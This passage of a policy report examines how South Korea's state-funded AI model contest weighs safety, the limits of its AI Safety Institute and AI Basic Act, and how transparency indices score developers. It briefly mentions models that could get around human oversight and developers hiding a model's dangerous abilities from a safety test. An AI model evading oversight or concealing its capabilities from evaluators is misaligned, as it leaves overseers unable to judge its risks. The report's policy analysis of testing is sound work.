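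The ministry then looked for a replacement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender* (2026) reports that NC AI, Kakao and KT joined Naver in declining to apply. The place went to a start-up, Motif Technologies. Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine public tests, while Upstage's scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. The ministry still eliminated Motif in August, which Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung attributed to somewhat lower marks for usability and practical application.

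Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The objection evidently failed, because the ministry was still planning to choose among the other three teams in October.

### How much safety counted

*독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) details the ministry's August breakdown of the second round, which lets readers check whether each part included safety.

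| Part of the evaluation | Points | Judge | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global benchmark | 25 | Artificial Analysis, a private testing company | None, apart from one test that covers false answers |
| Korean benchmark | 15 | National Information Society Agency (NIA) | One of seven subjects |
| Expert review | 35 | Ten outside experts | No separate item, but LG got credit for managing risks |
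| Professional users | 15 | 49 heads of AI start-ups | None known |
| General public | 10 | 185 randomly chosen people | None known |

The seven subjects in NIA's benchmark are mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction-following. The breakdown doesn't give their weights, but if they counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 points out of 100.

The four teams' total scores across this benchmark's seven subjects were also close together. SK Telecom had the highest, 13.4 out of 15, and the average was 13.05, so the lowest score must have been at least about 12.

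The global benchmark tests office work, coding, science and reasoning. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026) lists its nine tests, and the closest to a safety test checks whether a model invents facts. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that LG ranked ninth in the world on that test. That is useful information for a hospital or a tax office, but it isn't evidence about catastrophic risk, and a model that rarely invents facts could also be more useful to an attacker.

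Safety may have helped LG stay in the contest. LG had the lowest benchmark score of the four but the highest expert score, and the experts had rated its risk management well. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, puts SK Telecom's total at 70.6 and Upstage's at 69.9, with LG third. Together with the published averages, these totals imply that LG and Motif averaged about 67.4. LG's lead over Motif could therefore have been as large as nearly five points or as small as a tenth of a point. If it was a tenth of a point, almost anything the experts liked about LG would have been decisive.

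No team is known to have lost its place over safety. Naver failed the independence rule, NC AI missed the top four, and the ministry's explanation for Motif concerned usefulness. There is also no publicly known safety failure that would disqualify a team regardless of its other scores.

The independence rule affects safety indirectly, because a team that trains from scratch can filter and document its own data but must do all of its own safety training.

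### A safety institute that tests after release

The Korea AI Safety Institute, a South Korean government body, could test the contest's models for severe risks. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national attention: models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. The institute tests Korean and foreign models for cyber, national security and autonomous-agent risks, according to 정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

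The weakness is that none of the 42 models the institute had evaluated by August 2026 was evaluated before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the institute to receive models before release. The ministry wouldn't say whether it planned to create one.

The ministry published the institute's safety evaluation of one Korean model, Kanana Essence 1.5. The model scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The ministry had left Kanana's developer, Kakao, off the contest's initial shortlist. No such published evaluation is known for the three companies the ministry supports.

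Money Today contrasts this with the US, where five companies take part in pre-release tests by a Commerce Department centre. In August the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with advanced closed models, but exempting models with open weights. South Korea would gain little by copying that exemption. LG published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, so only a test before release could have kept a dangerous version off the internet.

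### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the first-round results. It requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on what they have done.

The Act's enforcement decree applies these duties only above 10²⁶ FLOP of total training compute, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious the risk could be.

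None of this comes close to covering the models in the contest. LG's original K-EXAONE has about 23 billion active parameters, and LG trained it on about 11 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 1.5% of the threshold. K-EXAONE 2.0, with about 37 billion active parameters, would need about 450 trillion tokens to reach it.

The ministry's support is also too small to get a team there. It provides about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors per team for six months, or roughly 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds. Each can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that:

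C = 1,000 × (0.4 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A team that spent all six months on a single training run would reach about 14% of the threshold. Lower-precision arithmetic could double that share, and companies can add their own processors. Even so, the law's main safety duties were evidently not written for this contest.

Enforcement is mild as well. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and a developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to comply. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Losing processors worth 40 billion won would hurt a developer far more, so the ministry has much more power as a funder than as a regulator.

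The Act has separate rules for AI in high-impact uses such as healthcare, regardless of the model's size. These rules can require risk management and human oversight of a particular service, but they don't require developers to test a model for weapons knowledge before publishing its weights.

### The frontier programme

The government reconsidered the contest in the autumn of 2026. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had described its evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards". In October the ministry decided to keep the contest and add a much larger frontier programme. It will choose the contest's two winners in February 2027, and it has budgeted 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for the frontier programme, which is due to start in March (The Korea Times' *Korea's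 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026)).

Bae told parliament that the frontier programme would need more than 10,000 GPUs (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*). If these were B200s running as efficiently as in the calculation above, they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in just over four months. The Act's safety duties could then apply to a Korean state-funded model for the first time.

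The new programme's purpose also makes testing more important. Bae wants a model that can respond to the threat from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. A model that can find weaknesses before Mythos does could probably exploit them too. The same applies to a smaller state-funded contest for a security model, which Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026) describes as a match between two teams, SK Telecom with Upstage and Naver Cloud with LG. Naver could return to state support through this contest.

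The ministry planned the frontier money as a grant but changed it to an equity investment, partly to avoid giving so much to two chosen firms. In the contest, the ministry can enforce a safety condition by ending its loan of processors after six months. Once it has bought shares, it can't easily get the money back, so to enforce a condition it would have to invest in instalments or write a right to delay a release into the investment agreement. A government shareholder could use its votes to insist on testing, but it would also lose money if a test delayed the product.

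There is still time to add such terms. Ministry officials said in October that they hadn't settled the selection criteria, the corporate structure or whether to allow foreign investors (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). The state-run Korea Development Bank will review the finances. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose recipients around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

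The criteria for the contest's third round were also undecided in October. Choi Dong-won, the official responsible, said the ministry was discussing them with the three remaining firms. He said the aims were to get a good model and help the AI industry develop, and didn't mention safety. The firms know a lot about which tests work, but they have little reason to propose one that could stop them from releasing a model.

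### Japan, India and the EU

Other funders publish less about their scoring. Japan's NEDO, the technology agency that funds developers under GENIAC, releases one-page summaries of the projects it supports. One of them, *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*, describes the company Asilla's plan to adapt Alibaba's Qwen models to interpret security-camera footage, using more than 8 million recordings of unusual events. Asilla will compare its models with existing ones on how well they identify and understand events and how accurate they are in real settings.

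Accuracy matters for safety here because a false alarm could send a guard after an innocent shopper. But an average accuracy score can hide higher error rates for some groups of people, and the summary doesn't mention a test for this. Another NEDO summary, for the company ABEJA, has a heading on publishing results and exempts models trained on clients' data. The contracts behind these summaries may contain safety terms, but no public GENIAC contract with such terms has been found, including for Sakana AI.

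India's government supports developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen through the IndiaAI Mission, mainly with subsidised processors. The mission has a separate area of work called "Safe and Trusted AI", which pays universities and others to build tools for tasks such as detecting bias and auditing algorithms. This work could produce tests that every Indian developer can use, but it doesn't oblige any of them to do so. No public IndiaAI contract is known to make support for a model depend on a safety result.

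The EU has the strongest general procedures for reviewing funded projects and enforcing grant conditions. Applicants for its research grants complete an ethics self-assessment, which includes questions about AI, and outside reviewers may examine the project later. The standard grant agreement lets the funder suspend payments or reduce a grant if the recipient breaks its obligations. A consortium that promised a dangerous-capability report as a deliverable could lose money if it failed to produce one. But the funder can enforce only what the consortium promised, and a promise to "follow ethical principles" is too vague to justify withholding a payment. We found no grant agreement for OpenEuroLLM that names a dangerous-capability report.

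Europe also awards free time on its supercomputers. The Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, which supported the Latvian company Tilde, required a model of at least 30 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Winners had to release their models openly for non-commercial use or publish their findings. This condition promotes openness, but it would reduce safety if a model were dangerous and had not been tested first.

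In the table, a dash means that the point is not settled.

| Programme | Safety promise from applicants | Main deliverable | Who checks | Can the funder withhold support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | No pass mark known | A new model each round | Experts, users, NIA, Artificial Analysis | Yes, at the end of each round |
| South Korea's frontier programme | Not yet decided | A model at or near the frontier | Not yet decided | Depends on the investment agreement |
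| GENIAC | – | A model and a plan for using it | – | – |
| IndiaAI Mission | – | Models for Indian languages and uses | – | – |
| EU research grants | Ethics self-assessment | Whatever the grant agreement lists | EU staff and outside reviewers | Yes, for breaking the agreement |

### What an enforceable condition needs

Naver's removal shows that a funder can enforce a rule against a leading company. The ministry's rule specified the stage at which a model stopped being independent, and experts could check compliance by examining where Naver's weights came from. Naver broke the rule and lost its place, along with the processors that came with it.

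A safety condition could work in the same way. The ministry could require a team to give the AI Safety Institute 30 days to test the finished model, and a copy with the refusals removed, before publishing any weights. The institute would check whether either version helps with weapons or cyberattacks. A team that published early would get no processors in the next round.

Each part is necessary. If the rule said only that models must be "safe", a team could claim to comply by citing its score on Korean history. If nobody checked, only careful developers would spend money on tests. If the result had no effect on support, a team that was behind schedule could skip the test and accept the criticism.

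If the ministry cut a team's funding whenever its model scored high on a test of weapons knowledge, the team would have a reason to hide the model's abilities, for instance by handing over a version that still refused to answer dangerous questions. It would be better to make funding depend on full cooperation with the test, and to use the result only to decide whether and how the team may release the model. A team that found and reported a serious danger would then keep its funding.

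The ministry should also publish the institute's findings, because it would be promoting a model as a national success while deciding whether to hold it back over a test result.

### The burden on small teams

Critics of such conditions can point out that the contest is already hard on small companies. In January, a start-up official told Korea JoongAng Daily that forming and running a large consortium was "itself a heavy burden" (*Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Motif built the contest's highest-scoring model with a small research staff, according to Ryu. If it had needed to hire virologists and penetration testers, it might never have entered, leaving only large companies and Upstage in the contest.

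This is a good argument against making each team organise its own expert tests, but a much weaker one against testing, because teams in the contest didn't have to design or run the main performance tests. The ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to evaluate all the models, and it sought a contractor to build new Korean evaluation data as early as August 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Independent AI Models to Undergo Korean Evaluation* (2025). When people suspected teams of tuning their models to the benchmark, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation. A funder that can organise independent tests and investigations for mathematics and coding can also organise them for cyberattacks.

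Developers can also use some shared safety tools. The Telecommunications Technology Association, which helps manage the contest, built AssurAI, a safety benchmark of 9,560 test items, with Kakao and KAIST under a ministry project. 정 reports in *카카오 경량언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다* that Kakao used it on two models with only 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, so the test is practical for small releases. It covers ordinary harms such as violence, crime and sexual content, so it would only be a first check. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* also lists a safety consulting service, which could help a start-up prepare for the harder tests.

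The cost would be small next to what the ministry already spends. One per cent of a team's processor support for six months is 400 million won, about $300,000. That wouldn't pay for anything like OpenAI's testing of Astra, but it could cover automated tests of biological and cyber knowledge, and some specialists' time if the scores were worrying. The institute has already tested 42 models, so it should be able to handle the three that each round of the contest produces.

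## What transparency indices and trackers measure, and whom they leave out

A ministry that wants an outside opinion of a developer could look it up in a public index. This works for OpenAI or Anthropic but rarely for a state-backed developer. Of TII, G42, SDAIA, Humain, Naver, LG, Sakana AI, AI Singapore, OpenEuroLLM and the Apertus team, only G42 and Naver have a score in any of the three most detailed indices. The reasons for leaving out the other eight differ from one index to the next.

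### SaferAI: scoring promises

SaferAI grades only published safety frameworks. Its March 2026 study, by Stelling and colleagues, covered the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising in Seoul to do so. The study excluded model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them and partly because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped.

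The study has 65 criteria, which the team adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups:

- *Identification* covers how a company looks for risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- *Analysis* covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would measure that.
- *Treatment* covers safeguards and monitoring.
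- *Governance* covers who decides and who checks the decision.

Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 100%. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others reviewed the results. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

| Group of criteria | G42 | Naver | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of all 12 |
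|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 17% | 7% | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Analysis | 18% | 7% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Treatment | 24% | 8% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 38% | 17% | 49% | 35% | 11% | 20% |
| Overall | 24% | 10% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The published reasons make favouritism easier to detect, but a company advised by SaferAI is still likely to write the kind of framework that SaferAI rewards.

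G42's rank also depends on governance. Its average for the other three groups of criteria is about 20%, which would put it fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. It scored 90% on three governance criteria, which deserve different amounts of credit. One is having a risk committee, which G42 fills with its own managers. Another is sharing information, but the recipients include the UAE government, which is not independent of G42.

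The third was for external audits. Stelling and colleagues quote a commitment to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", which is firmer than the review of the framework's adequacy described in G42's own summary.

Naver's best marks were 90% each, for its evaluation schedule and for giving its board the final say. The schedule comes from the 2024 framework and is missing from the July 2026 revision, so Naver's overall score of 10% is out of date and may now be too high. Anthropic's 34% is also for an old version of its framework, from before the company dropped its pause pledge.

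All these scores are very low, partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, so the companies could do much better without inventing anything. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five companies that the study treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may be able to learn from smaller developers, though it is also easier to make a strict promise when your models are far from triggering it.

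### Stanford: scoring disclosure

Stanford's index measures how much a company reveals about its foundation model, a large general model that can serve as the basis for many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use afterwards.

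Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The team searched for public information on the other six, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Each company could respond before the scores became final, and the average score rose by nearly ten points during this stage, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into responding to it.

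The average score on the index was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. These scores measure disclosure, not safety, so a company can earn the point for disclosing its risk thresholds whether they are strict or lax.

The team excludes developers that aren't companies, reasoning that their practices naturally differ from those of businesses. This rules out AI Singapore and the Apertus team, and presumably SDAIA, TII and the European consortia. G42, Humain, Naver, LG and Sakana AI are companies, so the rule doesn't explain their absence.

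Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and left ten unscored, but name only nine of the ten. Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. None of the five state-backed or state-linked companies just mentioned is among the nine, though one could be the unnamed tenth. Three of the nine are Chinese, but the paper doesn't cover who owns them, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them has state funding.

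### The Future of Life Institute: grading a mixture

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more beyond documentation than the other indices and trackers do. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include the dangerous-capability tests a company has run, its models' results on safety benchmarks, its response to serious incidents, its protection of whistleblowers and its work for armed forces.

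Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. Each graded the domains in their area of expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or split between B and D.

| Company | Overall grade | Numerical score | Safety frameworks |
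|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, but OpenAI was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+ and Google DeepMind was just above a C-.

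A few indicators measure things other than safety practice. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and five of the nine companies did. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could test its models carefully and still oppose that policy.

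The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, using a public leaderboard from April 2026, and for their continued investment in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral meets this requirement for Europe and the Chinese companies for Asia, so it doesn't bring in any companies from South Korea, Japan, Singapore or the Gulf. The institute says it plans to cover more regions.

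Many state-backed developers would start at a disadvantage if the index included them, because one indicator measures whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning. That is close to impossible for a developer that publishes its weights.

### Who has a score

The remaining two instruments are narrower. The Midas Project's tracker covers only companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so it leaves out any developer that did not sign. The European Open Source AI Index records which parts of a model are open to inspection. A dash in the table means the point is not settled.

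| Developer | SaferAI | Stanford | Future of Life Institute | Original Seoul signatory? | European Open Source AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | Not scored | Not scored | Yes | – |
| Naver | 10% | Not scored | Not scored | Yes | – |
| TII | Not scored: no framework | Not scored | Not scored | Yes | – |
| SDAIA | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No | – |
| Humain | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No | – |
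| LG AI Research | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No | – |
| Sakana AI | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No | – |
| AI Singapore | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No | – |
| OpenEuroLLM | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No | – |
| Apertus team | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No | Listed |
| *For comparison:* Anthropic | 34% | Scored | C+ | Yes | – |
| *For comparison:* Mistral | Not scored: no framework | Scored | F | Yes | – |

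TII and LG both have blanks in the SaferAI column, but only TII had promised a framework. SaferAI distinguishes between them only by naming TII in a footnote. Naver published a weak framework and got a public score of 10%, which looks worse than TII's blank. A developer worried about its reputation might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing.

The Future of Life Institute avoids this by grading companies that have no framework. Mistral and DeepSeek got an F in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba, which also had no published framework, got a D-, largely because the experts gave credit for Chinese regulation, which the institute had summarized for them. Experts grading LG or TII would need similar help with Korean or Emirati law, and would have to decide how much credit a developer deserves for rules that may not apply to its models. South Korea's main safety duties, for example, apply only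 to models trained with far more compute than LG's K-EXAONE.

### Why the rankings disagree

SaferAI scores promises, Stanford scores disclosure, the European Open Source AI Index records openness, and the Future of Life Institute grades a mix of factors, including conduct. Because they measure different things, a company can do well on one and badly on another, and both results can be correct.

IBM leads Stanford's index, which measures disclosure, but has no score from SaferAI, which rates companies' promises, because it has no framework for severe risks. Google outscored OpenAI 41 to 35 in Stanford's index, but OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind in the other two.

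A developer can let anyone download its model without disclosing what data went into it or who tested it. Alibaba and DeepSeek both offer their models for download, but *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores them at only 26 and 32. Writer, which keeps its model's weights closed, scored 72.

The gap between promises and conduct matters most for safety. SaferAI gave xAI's framework 16%, close to the median, but the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F. SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, so xAI got credit for its commitments despite the missing model card for Grok 4. G42's score of 24% likewise doesn't depend on whether anyone applied its framework to Jais 3.

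Even two teams that both assess promises can rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind uses more discretionary wording, though a one-point lead means little. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its frameworks domain, but its own graders put Google DeepMind ahead. Both companies had published fuller frameworks by then, so it's hard to know how much of the reversal comes from the change of graders.

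### An illustration with Apertus

The table applies six of Stanford's published indicators to OpenAI and Apertus, only as an illustration. The OpenAI results are Stanford's own and cover the o3 model. The Apertus column is an informal reading of what the Apertus team has published.

| Indicator | OpenAI (o3) | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Names its web crawler and explains how sites can opt out | Yes | Doubtful |
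| Discloses the size of the training data | No | Yes: 15 trillion tokens |
| Discloses the compute for the final training run | No | Yes: 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Releases the weights | No | Yes |
| Tests for risks before release and publishes the results | Yes | Probably |
| Names the outside parties it hired to test for risks | Yes | Probably not |

Apertus gets about four points and OpenAI three, but replacing one indicator could reverse the order. OpenAI passed the indicator on whether a developer measures how well its safeguards work. If that indicator replaced the one on data size and Apertus failed it, OpenAI would lead by four to three.

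According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned the point for the crawler indicator by naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. That was its only point out of 12 for data acquisition. The Apertus team might not get the point, although it applied website owners' objections even to old copies of their pages, because its training-data summary for Apertus 1.5 left out the crawler details.

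A more serious weakness of the indicator on risk tests is that a developer would get one point for either a table of refusal rates or months of biological testing. A ministry can use a disclosure index to find out whether test results exist, but someone still has to read them to judge how thorough the tests were.

### Whether indices improve behaviour

There is decent evidence that Stanford's index has made companies disclose more. In 2024, the participating companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A separate study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' weights from theft had published nothing about those protections by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to disclosures that companies made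 for the index.

But fewer companies are taking part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted sent in a report, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. The team approached a wider range of companies the second time, which may explain some of the lower rate, but the number of reports also halved. One company said it was too busy, and another said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer.

The average score also fell, from 58 to 41. Because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, growing secrecy doesn't account for the whole drop. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google's delay in releasing documents for Gemini 2.5 drew attention from British lawmakers.

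The evidence that indices change safety practice is weaker. Zhipu AI failed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), and a year later it received a D- and was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions. But the Future of Life Institute notes that companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe, and the risk of a fine probably motivates them more than a low grade does. It also found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause despite being graded repeatedly.

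Other kinds of scrutiny, such as press reporting, may prompt more disclosure than indices do. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so after journalists revealed that the policy restricted what former staff could say about the company.

Naver is the only state-backed developer that can be tracked both before and after being scored. Four months after SaferAI's March 2026 study gave Naver 10%, the company published the revision that dropped its rules on severe risks. Nothing suggests that the score caused the change.

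The scores go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, and it reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the March percentages are no longer SaferAI's latest.

### What it would take to score the rest

Scoring the missing developers needn't be very expensive. Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent with their own staff on the six companies that sent no report. On average, the agent found more information than the staff on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. People still had to check the agent's findings, because some looked relevant but weren't.

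Language could be a bigger obstacle. A Chinese-speaking team member ran an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the team still warns that it may have missed information that is hard to find in English. Scoring LG, Naver, Sakana AI and SDAIA would require people who read Korean, Japanese and Arabic.

The governments backing these developers could solve much of this problem by requiring them to draft their own transparency reports. Stanford gave companies four weeks to report on its 100 indicators, and up to two more weeks on request. South Korea's ministry could require the same report, in Korean and English, from the three teams in its contest before giving them processors for the next six months. The ministry would learn which tests each team claims to have run, though the contest would still lack a safety test.
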